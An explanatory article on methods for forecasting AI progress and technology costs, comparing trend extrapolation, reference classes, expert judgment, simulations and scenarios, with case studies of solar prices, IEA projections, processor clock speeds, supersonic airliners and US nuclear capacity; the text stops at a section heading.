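# Forecasting AI: which methods suit steady trends, plateaus and sudden jumps

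## What questions are asked about future AI, and what methods can answer them?

AI forecasting means estimating how capable artificial intelligence will become, how soon, and with what effects on the economy and society. Some research groups track measured quantities, such as the computing power used to train a model. Others survey specialists for dates and probabilities, and some government offices write scenarios without probabilities. The best-known forecasts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. Most questions that can be checked within a few years are much narrower.

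They also differ in kind, and a method that works well on one kind can be close to useless on another.

### Five kinds of question

A metric question is about the value of a measured quantity on a given date. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the "time horizon" of models, which is the length of software task a model can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a human expert. One metric question is how long the longest time horizon at 80% success will be at the end of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. The baseline in April was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours at the end of the year.

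A threshold question fixes the level and leaves the date open, such as when a model will first complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success. The same panel's median expert answered 2030, and the median superforecaster answered 2028. Metric and threshold questions draw on the same data, but how much an error in the level affects the date depends on how fast the quantity is growing. If it doubles every seven months, misjudging its level by a factor of two shifts the date by only seven months. But if the curve flattens just under the threshold, a tiny error in the level makes the date wrong by years.

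An event question is about whether something will happen by a given date, for example whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 or 2040. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland gives 2%, 40% and 80% for those dates, while the panel's medians for 2030 were about 20%. Mayland's 2% for 2027 came from the prize rules. Under the Clay Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, it considers a solution only after the solution has been published in a qualifying outlet, two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

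On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The proof consists of some 17 million lines of code, and two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the result and defended the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation. Although AI has helped to solve a prize problem, the 2027 question will still almost certainly resolve as "no" on Mayland's reading of its wording.

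A feedback question is about how fast AI will improve once it does much of the work of improving AI. With the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely it was that "effective compute" would rise as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. Doubling the computing power and halving the amount that algorithms need for the same result counts as a fourfold rise. The median expert gave 20% and the median superforecaster 8%. When they were asked to assume that AI systems had first outperformed human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects, the medians were 20.5% and 18%. With 18 participants the figures are fragile, but the conditional version shows what evidence would raise the superforecasters' estimate.

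A planning question is about what to prepare for when people disagree about the probabilities. One example is whether a retraining scheme would still make sense if AI displaced far more workers than expected. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) is a tool for policymakers facing such questions. It describes futures in which AI progress slows, continues or takes off, and deliberately gives no likelihood for any of them.

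### Five methods

Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements of a quantity and extends it. Driverless cars provided an estimated 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024. Doubling that share every year gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which are exactly Mayland's forecasts. A scaling law is a similar tool, a fitted formula that gives a model's prediction error from its size, its training data and the computing power used, so the forecaster enters the details of a planned training run instead of a date. Either way, the forecaster assumes that whatever produced the old data will continue. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude that extrapolation therefore cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus.

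The reference-class method starts from a list of similar past cases. The forecaster calculates the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred, called the base rate, and uses it as a starting probability. The forecaster assumes that the new case belongs on the list, and the result depends heavily on which cases are included. For example, mathematicians have solved one Millennium Prize Problem since the Clay Institute announced the prizes in 2000. Seven problems over 25 years make 175 problem-years with one success, which implies a chance of about 16% that at least one of the other six will be solved in any five-year period. Mayland objects that the problems are much older than the prizes, about a century old on average. Counting from their origins gives 700 problem-years and a chance of about 4%. Both counts cover periods when people worked on the problems without modern AI.

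Expert judgment uses what respondents know to answer a question with probabilities or dates, usually reported as a median. Surveys, forecasting tournaments and prediction markets all use this method. It can draw on evidence that trend curves leave out. For example, the largest influence on Mayland's Millennium forecast was a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. The method relies on forecasters who did well on past questions also doing well on new ones. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere doubts that they always will, because a habit of expecting slow change works well on short-term questions but may mislead on long-term ones. Answers also vary widely with the question's wording. In a 2023 survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss, AI researchers' median date was 2047 for machines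 that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Simulations use equations about causes instead of a fitted curve. Tom Davidson's 2023 model, for example, uses the rate at which AI can substitute for human researchers, the fall in hardware costs and the gains in training efficiency to estimate a range of speeds at which AI could go from human level to far beyond it. This method can work even if the future as a whole does not resemble the past, but the causal links must hold in conditions that nobody has measured. Sarma and colleagues also point out that the most uncertain parameters have the most influence on the result.

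In scenario planning, planners combine the most important uncertainties into a handful of coherent stories and test their decisions against them. The Government Office for Science built five stories from six uncertainties, including capability, adoption and global cooperation. Sarma and colleagues want policymakers to use forecasts in much the same way. Of the five methods, scenario planning relies least on the future resembling the past. But Sempere suspects that scenario writers may presume even more strongly than forecasters that they know the general course of future events, and may have no way of noticing that none of their stories fits.

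### Four shapes of progress

Suppose the best AI score on some test has risen by 2 points a year, from 10 to 12 to 14. Here are four ways it might continue.

| Shape | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 16 | 18 | 20 |
| Plateau | 10 | 12 | 14 | 14.5 | 14.7 | 14.8 |
| Jump | 10 | 12 | 14 | 36 | 38 | 40 |
| Change of trend | 10 | 12 | 14 | 18 | 22 | 26 |

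The rows are identical up to year 2, so a line through the data gives the same forecast for all of them. In the jump, the year 3 score is 20 points above the trend, which is ten years of progress at the old rate, and then the old rate resumes. A jump that brings many years of progress at once is called a discontinuity. In the change of trend, the rate doubles. This is harder to spot because the year 3 score is only 2 points above the old trend, a gap that could easily be noise. By year 5 the gap is 6 points and still growing.

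Many quantities in AI grow by a constant factor instead of a constant amount, so a "steady" trend in them means a constant doubling time. Task lengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours in successive years are exactly on trend, even though each value is larger than all the earlier ones combined.

Steady progress can look like a jump to someone who watches only its effects. In chess, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* found no discontinuity of more than ten years' progress in the ratings of the best programs on a Swedish list between 1984 and 2018. The most notable was one of four years, in 2008. But a steady rise in rating can change match results quickly. Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a player rated 100 points below the opponent can expect 36% of the points, and a player rated 100 points above can expect 64%. If draws are ignored, the chance of winning a 24-game match rises from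 about 5% to about 89%. A program that gains 50 points a year would make that change in four years. Its rating chart would show nothing unusual, but a spectator who saw only the title matches would see an unlikely winner become a clear favourite.

Steady improvement can similarly produce a sharp rise in success on tasks with many steps. If errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a ten-step task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it succeeds in 35% of attempts, and at 99% in 90%. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, which found that some apparently sudden gains in language models' abilities became smooth when the researchers scored the probabilities that models assigned to answers instead of marking each answer right or wrong. A forecaster who cares about effects therefore has to estimate both the path of the measured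 quantity and the level at which the effects begin, and the trend line helps only with the path.

### Capability, deployment and social change

Forecasters also disagree because they have different stages of the same process in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. The first is capability, when at least one system can do something, probably inside the company that built it. The second is deployment, when widely used products or workflows include the capability. The third is societal change, when AI has a measurable, large-scale effect in areas such as productivity, labour markets or national security.

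The gaps between these stages can be long. In US manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of launch, although user counts do not measure productivity. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. They contradict each other only if they also disagree about the lag. Some disputes remain even when definitions are clear. Sarma and colleagues report that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

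### Scoring a forecast

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's probabilities match how often events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about one in five of the events they give a 20% chance will occur. A single outcome isn't enough to judge calibration, and a forecaster who always gives the base rate can be well calibrated while providing very little information.

The Brier score also rewards forecasts that come close to the outcome. It is the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), averaged over all questions. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If the Millennium question for 2030 resolves as "yes", Mayland's 40% scores (0.4 − 1)² = 0.36, and the panel's median of roughly 20% scores 0.64. If it resolves as "no", the scores are 0.16 and 0.04. Mayland's forecast has the better expected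 score if the true chance of a "yes" is above 30%.

A forecaster's score means little without a baseline, and the usual minimum is a forecast of "no change". That baseline can be misleadingly hard to beat. Sempere imagines a world with a 2% chance each year of a great catastrophe, or about one every 50 years. Until one happens, forecasters who say 0% have the better record. If it happens in year 50, the forecaster who said 2% every year finishes only slightly ahead, with a Brier score of 0.0196 against 0.0200 for the one who said 0% (lower is better). A good average score is therefore weak evidence that someone can foresee rare jumps.

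Forecasts of a steadily growing quantity should be compared with the trend, because "no change" is too easy to beat. METR's time horizon at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, the 80% horizon would grow from 1.5 hours in April 2026 to about 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which is what the median expert predicted. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That made the experts' median more accurate than "no change", but no more accurate than extending the old trend.

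Experts sometimes greatly underestimate AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert forecast from late 2025 was that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Such errors tend to occur together, because one year of fast progress makes many low forecasts wrong. Twenty resolved questions about AI may therefore provide far fewer than twenty independent tests of the people who answered them.

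## How well does extrapolation predict technologies that improve steadily?

If an AI forecast has to beat the old trend to be useful, it helps to know how far off trend lines usually are. AI's records are too short to settle that, but other technologies have decades of data. Solar power is the main case here because forecasters have made so many predictions about it, many of them badly wrong. Farmer and Lafond (2015) report in *How predictable is technological progress?* that the capacity to generate one watt of solar electricity cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars, and $0.82 by 2013. From 1980 onwards, the price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year on average.

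### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore, a former chief executive of Intel, famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. The general version of Moore's law is that a technology's cost changes by a constant percentage each year:

cost in year t = cost in year 0 × e^(μt)

Here μ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the cost, and the formula's only input is the date. Solar modules have a μ of about −0.10, so their price falls by 9.5% a year and halves roughly every seven years.

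Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft costs. It replaces the date with cumulative production, the total amount ever made:

cost = starting cost × (cumulative production ÷ starting cumulative production)^b

Each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage, 1 − 2^b. For solar, *A key feedback loop* gives a fall of 20% per doubling, which makes b about −0.32. A module that costs $100 will cost $80 after one doubling, $64 after two and $51 after three. The usual explanation is that manufacturers learn by doing.

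Moore's law predicts that costs fall at a constant rate over time, while Wright's law predicts that they fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production. In 1979 Devendra Sahal pointed out that the two give the same forecast whenever production grows exponentially. If cumulative solar production doubles every three years and costs fall 20% with each doubling, they fall 7.2% a year, as under Moore's law. The forecasts differ only when the growth rate of production changes. If the doubling time shortened to two years, Wright's law would predict a fall of 10.6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 7.2%.

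### Testing the laws on old data

A curve that fits the past well may still forecast badly. Hindcasting is a stricter test, in which the researcher fits the formula only to data from before a past date and compares the forecast with what happened next. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, gives the example of steamships crossing the Atlantic. When aeroplanes and telegraphs arrived, nobody could tell whether crossing times were improving linearly or exponentially, so a forecaster might reasonably have chosen an exponential curve. Later voyages showed that the trend was linear.

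Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six formulas by hindcasting the costs of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, each with 10 to 39 years of data. Wright's law was the most accurate, with Moore's law close behind. A formula based only on annual production was less accurate over short periods. Another, which combined Moore's and Wright's laws, fitted past data well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

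The narrow win for Wright's law is less useful to forecasters than it seems, because the law gives the cost at a given level of production. To predict the cost in a given year, they must also forecast production. For example, *From Sputnik to Starship* finds that the cost of launching a kilogram into orbit follows Wright's law almost perfectly, and projects a fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. That projection assumes that the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year, the average since 2010. The starting year was chosen because the cost seems to have begun falling faster with each doubling of production around then.

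Agreement between Moore's law and Wright's law provides little reassurance that a forecast is right. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared the two laws' errors and found that in the vast majority of cases they had the same sign and a similar size, so when Moore's law is badly wrong about a technology, Wright's law usually is too.

Nagy and colleagues found that differences in forecast accuracy between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the formulas. Estimating the likely error for a particular technology from how erratic its past has been is therefore more useful than comparing formulas.

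### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond use a simple model in which the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a fixed drift, μ, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. Shocks accumulate, so if a shortage of materials raises the cost this year, next year's change starts from the higher cost, and the cost has no tendency to return to the old trend line.

Nagy and colleagues fitted a line through all the past data and extended it to make forecasts. Solar prices had recently risen above the line, so their solar forecast began with a sharp one-year drop. Farmer and Lafond instead start from the latest price and apply the average past change, which they found more accurate on average, especially at short range.

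Their forecast for τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, can go wrong in two ways. New shocks will arrive, and their contribution to the squared error grows in proportion to τ. The estimated drift will also be somewhat off, and that mistake repeats every year, so it contributes τ²/m. Together, in units of K²:

expected squared error = (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The first fraction accounts for having to estimate K as well, and matters only for short records. The two terms in the second bracket are equal when τ = m, that is, when the forecast reaches as far ahead as the record goes back. Beyond that, not knowing the true slope is the larger source of error.

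The table applies the formula to solar modules, with K = 0.15. Farmer and Lafond used five yearly changes for most of their tests, and the full solar record had 33. For a forecast five years ahead based on five yearly changes, the squared error is 2 × 10 = 20. Its square root times 0.15 is 0.67, and e^0.67 is about 2, so the forecast price will typically be about twice or half the actual price.

| Past yearly changes (m) | Years ahead (τ) | τ + τ²/m | Expected squared error, in units of K² | Typical error for solar | Typical error with correlated shocks |
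|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 30.0 | 60.0 | factor of 3.2 | factor of 4.5 |
| 33 | 5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.6 |
| 33 | 10 | 13.0 | 13.9 | factor of 1.7 | factor of 2.1 |

The last column is included because the simple formula underestimates forecast errors. Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 hindcasts for 53 technologies, up to 20 years ahead. The squared errors grew with time much as the formula predicts, but were about twice as large as predicted. Shocks in successive years tend to run in the same direction, so Farmer and Lafond added a correlation parameter, θ, and set it to 0.63. With that value, the model matched the errors well across all 20 years. The match deserves some suspicion because they chose 0.63 to produce it, and direct estimates from the individual series averaged only about 0.25. The corrected formula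 is also only rough for records as short as five years.

Even so, the rows differ greatly. The central forecast is that the price will fall 63% in ten years. With the long record and correlated shocks, the typical range runs from an 83% fall to a 22% fall. With five yearly changes, it runs from a 92% fall to a 67% rise, which is too wide to be much use as a forecast. METR's series of AI time horizons starts in 2019, so its length is much closer to that of the short record than the long one.

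Farmer and Lafond found that longer records gave better forecasts, at least up to the 16 yearly changes they could test properly. If rates of progress often changed permanently, old data would be misleading and shorter records would give better forecasts. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead showed some sign of bias, with progress slightly slower than the trend implied, but few of the technologies had records long enough to test this.

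Fast-improving technologies were also more erratic. Transistor costs had a drift of −0.50 a year and a K of 0.24, compared with −0.10 and 0.15 for solar. With the correlated-shock formula and the full transistor record, a ten-year forecast of transistor costs would typically be off by a factor of 3.3, more than for solar. But at their average rate of decline, transistor costs fall by that factor in about 2.4 years, while solar costs take about 7.5 years to fall by the smaller factor of their own forecast error. It is therefore easier to predict when transistors will reach a hundredth of today's cost than when solar will, even though their cost in ten years is harder to predict.

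### Solar costs: the trend against the experts

From the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt, Farmer and Lafond's method forecast a median price for solar modules of about $0.15 per watt in 2030, with a 5% chance that the price would be higher than in 2013. On a natural-log scale, the median is 1.7 below the 2013 price, and the standard deviation of the forecast error 17 years ahead is about 1.03. A 2030 price equal to the 2013 price would therefore be 1.65 standard deviations above the median, which is why the chance of a higher price is about 5%.

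According to International Renewable Energy Agency data cited by Woodwell Climate Research Center (2026), solar prices fell 14% a year over the past decade. If module prices fell at that rate, they ended the decade 78% lower, compared with the 63% fall implied by the trend. The trend would have underestimated the fall by only about 0.7 times the typical error, which is an ordinary miss for the model. However, one technology over one decade is a weak test.

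Experts have predicted the costs of energy technologies less well than extrapolation has. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) compared past forecasts for six energy technologies with actual costs in 2019. Some came from expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a central estimate and a range. The others came from four models based on Moore's or Wright's law, fitted only to data available at the time. The models' ranges, from the 5th to the 95th percentile, contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did.

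A wide forecast range is more likely to contain the actual cost, and the models' 2030 forecasts generally have wider ranges than the experts'. But CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* reports that the models' medians were also closer to the actual costs for five of the six technologies. Both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six. Meng and colleagues suggest that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector at once. If so, the six results are far from independent. The researchers caution against assuming that models would be more accurate in most other cases. None of the forecasts extended more than ten years ahead.

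*Expert elicitation survey predicts 37% to 49% declines in wind energy costs* (2021) reports that wind power costs also fell far more in five years than experts had predicted in 2015. When researchers surveyed experts again in 2020, the cost forecasts for 2050 were half the earlier ones, evidently because the experts had taken the unexpected decline into account.

Specialists may have forecast less progress than they had just seen because they feared ridicule. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they predict an 80% fall in ten years. Solar prices fell by almost exactly that much, at 14% a year. But Gambhir also warned that prices might hit a floor, and solar prices did rise in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive.

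Another explanation is how modellers build their forecasts. *The momentum of the solar energy transition* points to old data, missing learning curves, built-in minimum costs and caps on how much solar anyone could install. *Are we too pessimistic?*, by Vatankhah Ghadim, Haas and colleagues, reviewed cost assumptions from 40 studies of solar, wind and batteries and found that they overestimated actual costs. pv magazine reports that about half of the solar projections for 2050 were no lower than today's prices, which would require progress to stop soon.

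### Solar deployment: too low and too high

The best-known failure is the International Energy Agency's (IEA) forecasting of new solar capacity. Between 2002 and 2010, the IEA projected that the world would add 1 to 5 gigawatts in 2015. The actual figure was 50, according to *Why does the IEA keep getting renewables wrong?* (2017) by Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit. Koomey's *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* describes how the agency raised its starting point each year to match the latest data and then drew a nearly flat line from there. Meanwhile, the quantity it was forecasting grew exponentially.

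The IEA replies that these scenarios are not forecasts and only show where existing policies lead. That is a reasonable defence of the scenarios, but not of the agency's separate five-year market forecasts, which Carbon Brief, a climate news site, found were also consistently too low. Those forecasts showed growth dropping in the first year and then holding steady, when it had actually increased every year for a decade. In 2021 the agency's forecast for that year's wind and solar additions was nearly 40% higher than its forecast a year earlier, according to Carbon Brief's *‘Exceptional new normal’*.

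The IEA still projects roughly flat solar additions. Its 2022 scenario for reaching net-zero emissions, which is meant to be ambitious, has additions peaking at 657 gigawatts a year in 2040. pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025) points out that the world had already reached 593 gigawatts in 2024. The agency's 2025 outlook has additions averaging 540 to 650 gigawatts a year up to 2035, according to TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035*. Growth may slow this time, but given the agency's record, its forecast alone is little reason to expect that.

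Extending the trend would have predicted annual solar additions better than assuming no growth, but still not well. Farmer and Lafond calculated that solar energy use had grown by 42.5% a year from 1983 to 2013. If that continued, and total energy use grew by 2.6% a year, solar would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They called this forecast crude and gave no error range. If annual additions of solar capacity had grown by 42.5% a year from 50 gigawatts in 2015, they would have reached about 1,200 gigawatts in 2024, twice the actual figure. Assuming no growth would have given a figure twelve times too low. Additions actually grew by an average of about 32% a year over that period.

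The deployment trend was therefore the better guide, but it slowed, while the cost trend did not. Farmer and Lafond's exploratory work had suggested that production was more likely than cost to depart systematically from exponential growth. They noted that a 1980 forecast for nuclear power based on production alone would have been far too optimistic. Growth in a technology's share must eventually slow because a share cannot exceed 100%. Costs have floors too, but solar costs were evidently still far above theirs.

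### Do the datasets contain only the winners?

All this evidence comes from technologies with long records, which are not a random sample of technologies. Nagy and colleagues included every series they could find with at least ten unbroken years of cost and production figures, which leaves out products that failed sooner. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, with a drift of +0.13 a year. They chose which to remove using each technology's complete record, which a forecaster working halfway through that period would not have had.

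Farmer and Lafond removed 13 technologies that weren't improving, but this probably distorts their results less than it appears to. Extrapolation extends the past cost trend, which for such technologies is usually flat or rising. Refined cane sugar is among the 13, yet Nagy and colleagues list it among the technologies they forecast best. For nuclear power, by contrast, experts missed the trend, and for several decades their forecasts of US costs were too low by about a factor of three. They have also underestimated the costs of green hydrogen and carbon capture, so their pessimism about solar doesn't extend to every technology.

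A technology that improves for years, attracts confident forecasts and then stalls is a more serious problem. The cost of building coal plants fell until about 1980 and then rose, and chip clock speeds stopped climbing after decades of growth. The data and the measured errors include some breaks of this kind, but there may be too few. Of the 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond kept, 39 are chemicals or metals. Much of the chemical data comes from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972, so those records stop just before the 1973 oil shock made many chemicals more expensive to produce. Farmer and Lafond repeated their analysis 10,000 times with half the technologies removed at random, and the errors grew in the same way. This shows that the result doesn't depend on a handful of odd cases, but the test can't detect a bias that the whole sample shares.

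For new technologies, forecasters must also decide what counts as experience. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, the machines that make hydrogen from water. A forecaster could count all electrolysers together, or count each design and region separately. Defensible choices lead to materially different cost projections, even with the same assumed fall in cost per doubling of experience.

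The error formula therefore gives the likely error only for a technology that belongs in this kind of dataset. Solar clearly belonged in 2013, after 33 years of price changes. About one in five technologies with a usable record showed no clear improvement, and the share is presumably higher among all technologies that someone once expected to become cheap. A forecaster with only five good years of data faces the factor of 4.5 in the table, plus a risk of failure that these datasets cannot measure.

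## Can a plateau be forecast?

Extrapolation cannot show when a trend will end. People who know the technology might do better, but shortly before growth stopped in processor speed, airliner speed and US nuclear capacity, specialists published forecasts that were far too high. However, the obstacles to growth were at least partly visible at the time.

### Processor clock speed

A processor's clock speed is the number of cycles it completes per second. In the 1990s it roughly doubled every two years, partly because engineers could follow a scaling rule that Robert Dennard and colleagues published in 1974. The National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011) explains that when transistors and their voltage shrink by a factor of 1.4, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, each switches 1.4 times as fast, and the energy per switch falls to about 0.36 times its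 previous level. The chip's power use stays about the same, since 2 × 1.4 × 0.36 is about 1, so the chip gets faster without getting hotter.

Dennard's scaling rule works only while the voltage keeps falling. Transistors leak a little current even when they are off, and this leakage doesn't shrink as the transistors do. Dennard's 1974 paper mentioned the problem, according to *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a review of the chip industry's forecasts.

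Knowing about the problem did not produce good forecasts. In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, an Intel conference paper, Gelsinger (2001) warned that on existing trends chips would soon need far too much power for any practical use, but also predicted that processors would run at 20 to 30 gigahertz (GHz) in 2010. Intel had reason to fear being too cautious, since its 1989 prediction of just over 0.25 GHz for 2000 had been much too low.

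The chip industry also published a joint roadmap, the ITRS. The 2001 edition forecast clock speeds of 11.5 GHz for 2010 (slides by Kahng, 2002). Two years later, ITRS's *Overall Roadmap Technology Characteristics* (2003) raised that to 15.1 GHz and forecast 53.2 GHz for 2018. These figures included a slowdown in growth from 33% a year before 2007 to 17% a year after 2010. But clock speeds almost stopped rising. In October 2004, Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) reported that Intel, whose fastest processor then ran at 3.6 GHz, had dropped its plans for a 4 GHz Pentium. A lecture by Gropp, *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling*, puts the practical limit since 2006 at around 4 GHz, so the 2003 forecast for 2010 was nearly four times too high.

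Even then the roadmap changed slowly. The 2006 edition still projected 20 GHz for 2012, and the roadmap's clock-speed model did not include power consumption among its limits until 2007, according to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2009). A physical limit on voltage had made faster chips hotter, and by then manufacturers had settled on a maximum of about 120 watts per chip because of reliability and the cost of packaging and cooling. Transistor counts kept rising, and manufacturers used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip, as Gelsinger had recommended.

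The roadmap is an imperfect test of forecasting, because its figures were partly targets for the industry. When the review's author asked whether the old figures had been predictions or ambitions, Dennard replied that "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game." In the roadmap's 1999 edition, the industry had warned of a "Red Brick Wall", a set of unsolved problems that could stop transistors from shrinking by 2005, and the 2001 edition brought the date forward to 2003. Engineers found ways round those problems, so the warning about transistor size was a false alarm, but the industry failed to foresee the end of the trend in clock speed.

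### Airliner speed

*Going Nowhere Fast*, in Invention & Technology, describes how passengers consistently moved to faster aircraft until the 1960s. Forecasts at a 1967 airline industry conference put the market for supersonic airliners at 1,250 between 1972 and 1978, according to FlightGlobal. The British Aircraft Corporation, which was developing Concorde with a French partner, expected to sell at least 250. Western airlines flew 14 Concordes and no other supersonic airliner.

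Concorde carried passengers at twice the speed of sound for decades, so physics did not stop this trend. Noise was one obstacle, because a supersonic aircraft produces a sonic boom along its whole supersonic route, in a strip tens of miles wide. *Advice and Dissent* recounts that President Kennedy's 1963 proposal for an American supersonic airliner already warned of "probable public reaction" to booms of moderate strength, especially at night, and compared stronger ones to nearby thunder or an explosion. In 1973 the US aviation regulator banned civil supersonic flight over land because of the noise, according to the Mercatus Center. The ban left mainly ocean routes for supersonic airliners.

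Cost was also an obstacle to supersonic airliners. Earlier airliners used technology from military aircraft that governments had already paid for, or were cheap enough for manufacturers to finance alone. A supersonic airliner would be faster than the fighters of the day and larger than existing passenger jets, and no manufacturer would pay to develop one alone. A chart of airliner speeds would not have shown that manufacturers could no longer develop faster airliners so cheaply.

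Around 1980, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment still estimated, in *Advanced High-Speed Aircraft*, that manufacturers could sell about 400 new supersonic airliners by 2010. The estimate assumed that someone could overcome the two known obstacles by making such an aircraft economically viable and environmentally acceptable. It measured potential demand in that case and gave no probability that it would happen.

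### Nuclear capacity

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) forecast that the country would have 825 to 1,500 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000. According to Gielecki and Hewlett's *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, capacity was 99 gigawatts in 1994, and utilities had not completed any reactor ordered after 1973. As with clock speed, the forecasts had been rising. In the late 1960s, Resources' *Atomic Power Plants* noted how consistently the AEC had raised its long-range projection.

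Much of the error came from the demand forecast. Electricity use grew by 8.3% a year from 1950 to 1973, but by only 2.9% a year from 1974 to 1993. Over the 27 years from 1973 to 2000, the higher rate would multiply demand by 8.6 and the lower rate by 2.2. If the AEC had assumed that the old growth would continue, that alone would have made its forecast about four times too high, even if nuclear power had won its expected share. The forecast was actually 8 to 15 times too high, so other errors would account for the remaining factor of two to four.

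Rising costs probably explain most of the rest. After inflation, plants begun in 1976 and 1977 cost 3.4 times as much per kilowatt as those begun ten years earlier. For the earlier plants, the average estimate rose from $298 per kilowatt at the start to $414 when they were half built, and the final cost was $623. The AEC could probably have seen the first of these increases by 1972. Utilities placed their last order in 1978, so the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island cannot have started the decline, though it led to stricter and more expensive safety rules.

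Forecasters were still too optimistic after orders for new nuclear plants had stopped. In 1979 the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, published a scenario in which nuclear capacity reached 340 gigawatts by 2000. In a much more pessimistic scenario, the government issued no new construction permits and utilities finished only the plants that already had them. Capacity then peaked at 152 gigawatts, about 50% more than actual capacity in 1994. Utilities had abandoned some of the plants they already had permits to build.

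### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

A forecaster who expects a plateau can fit an S-curve instead of an exponential. The most common kind is the logistic curve:

value in year t = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and t₀ is the inflection point, the date when the curve reaches half its ceiling and the yearly gains start to shrink. Long before t₀, the 1 in the formula is negligible, so the value is roughly K × e^(−rt₀) × e^(rt). A forecaster can therefore estimate r and the product K × e^(−rt₀) from early data, but not K itself, because a much higher ceiling with a later inflection point can give the same product.

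Both logistic curves in this table start at 1 and at first double every year.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 | 16 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 | 256 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 12 | 804 | 2,906 | 4,096 |
| 16 | 985 | 8,676 | 65,536 |

After six years the two logistic curves are only 6% apart, so measurements that are typically off by 10% could hardly separate them. By year 8 the gap is 22%, but the lower curve reaches its inflection point just two years later. The data therefore become informative about the ceiling only around the time the slowdown starts.

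Noise makes the ceiling still harder to estimate, because a curve-fitting program will return one even when the data contain no information about it. Two or three low readings at the end of the series can put the ceiling just above the latest value, and one high reading can move it far higher.

### Looking for constraints instead

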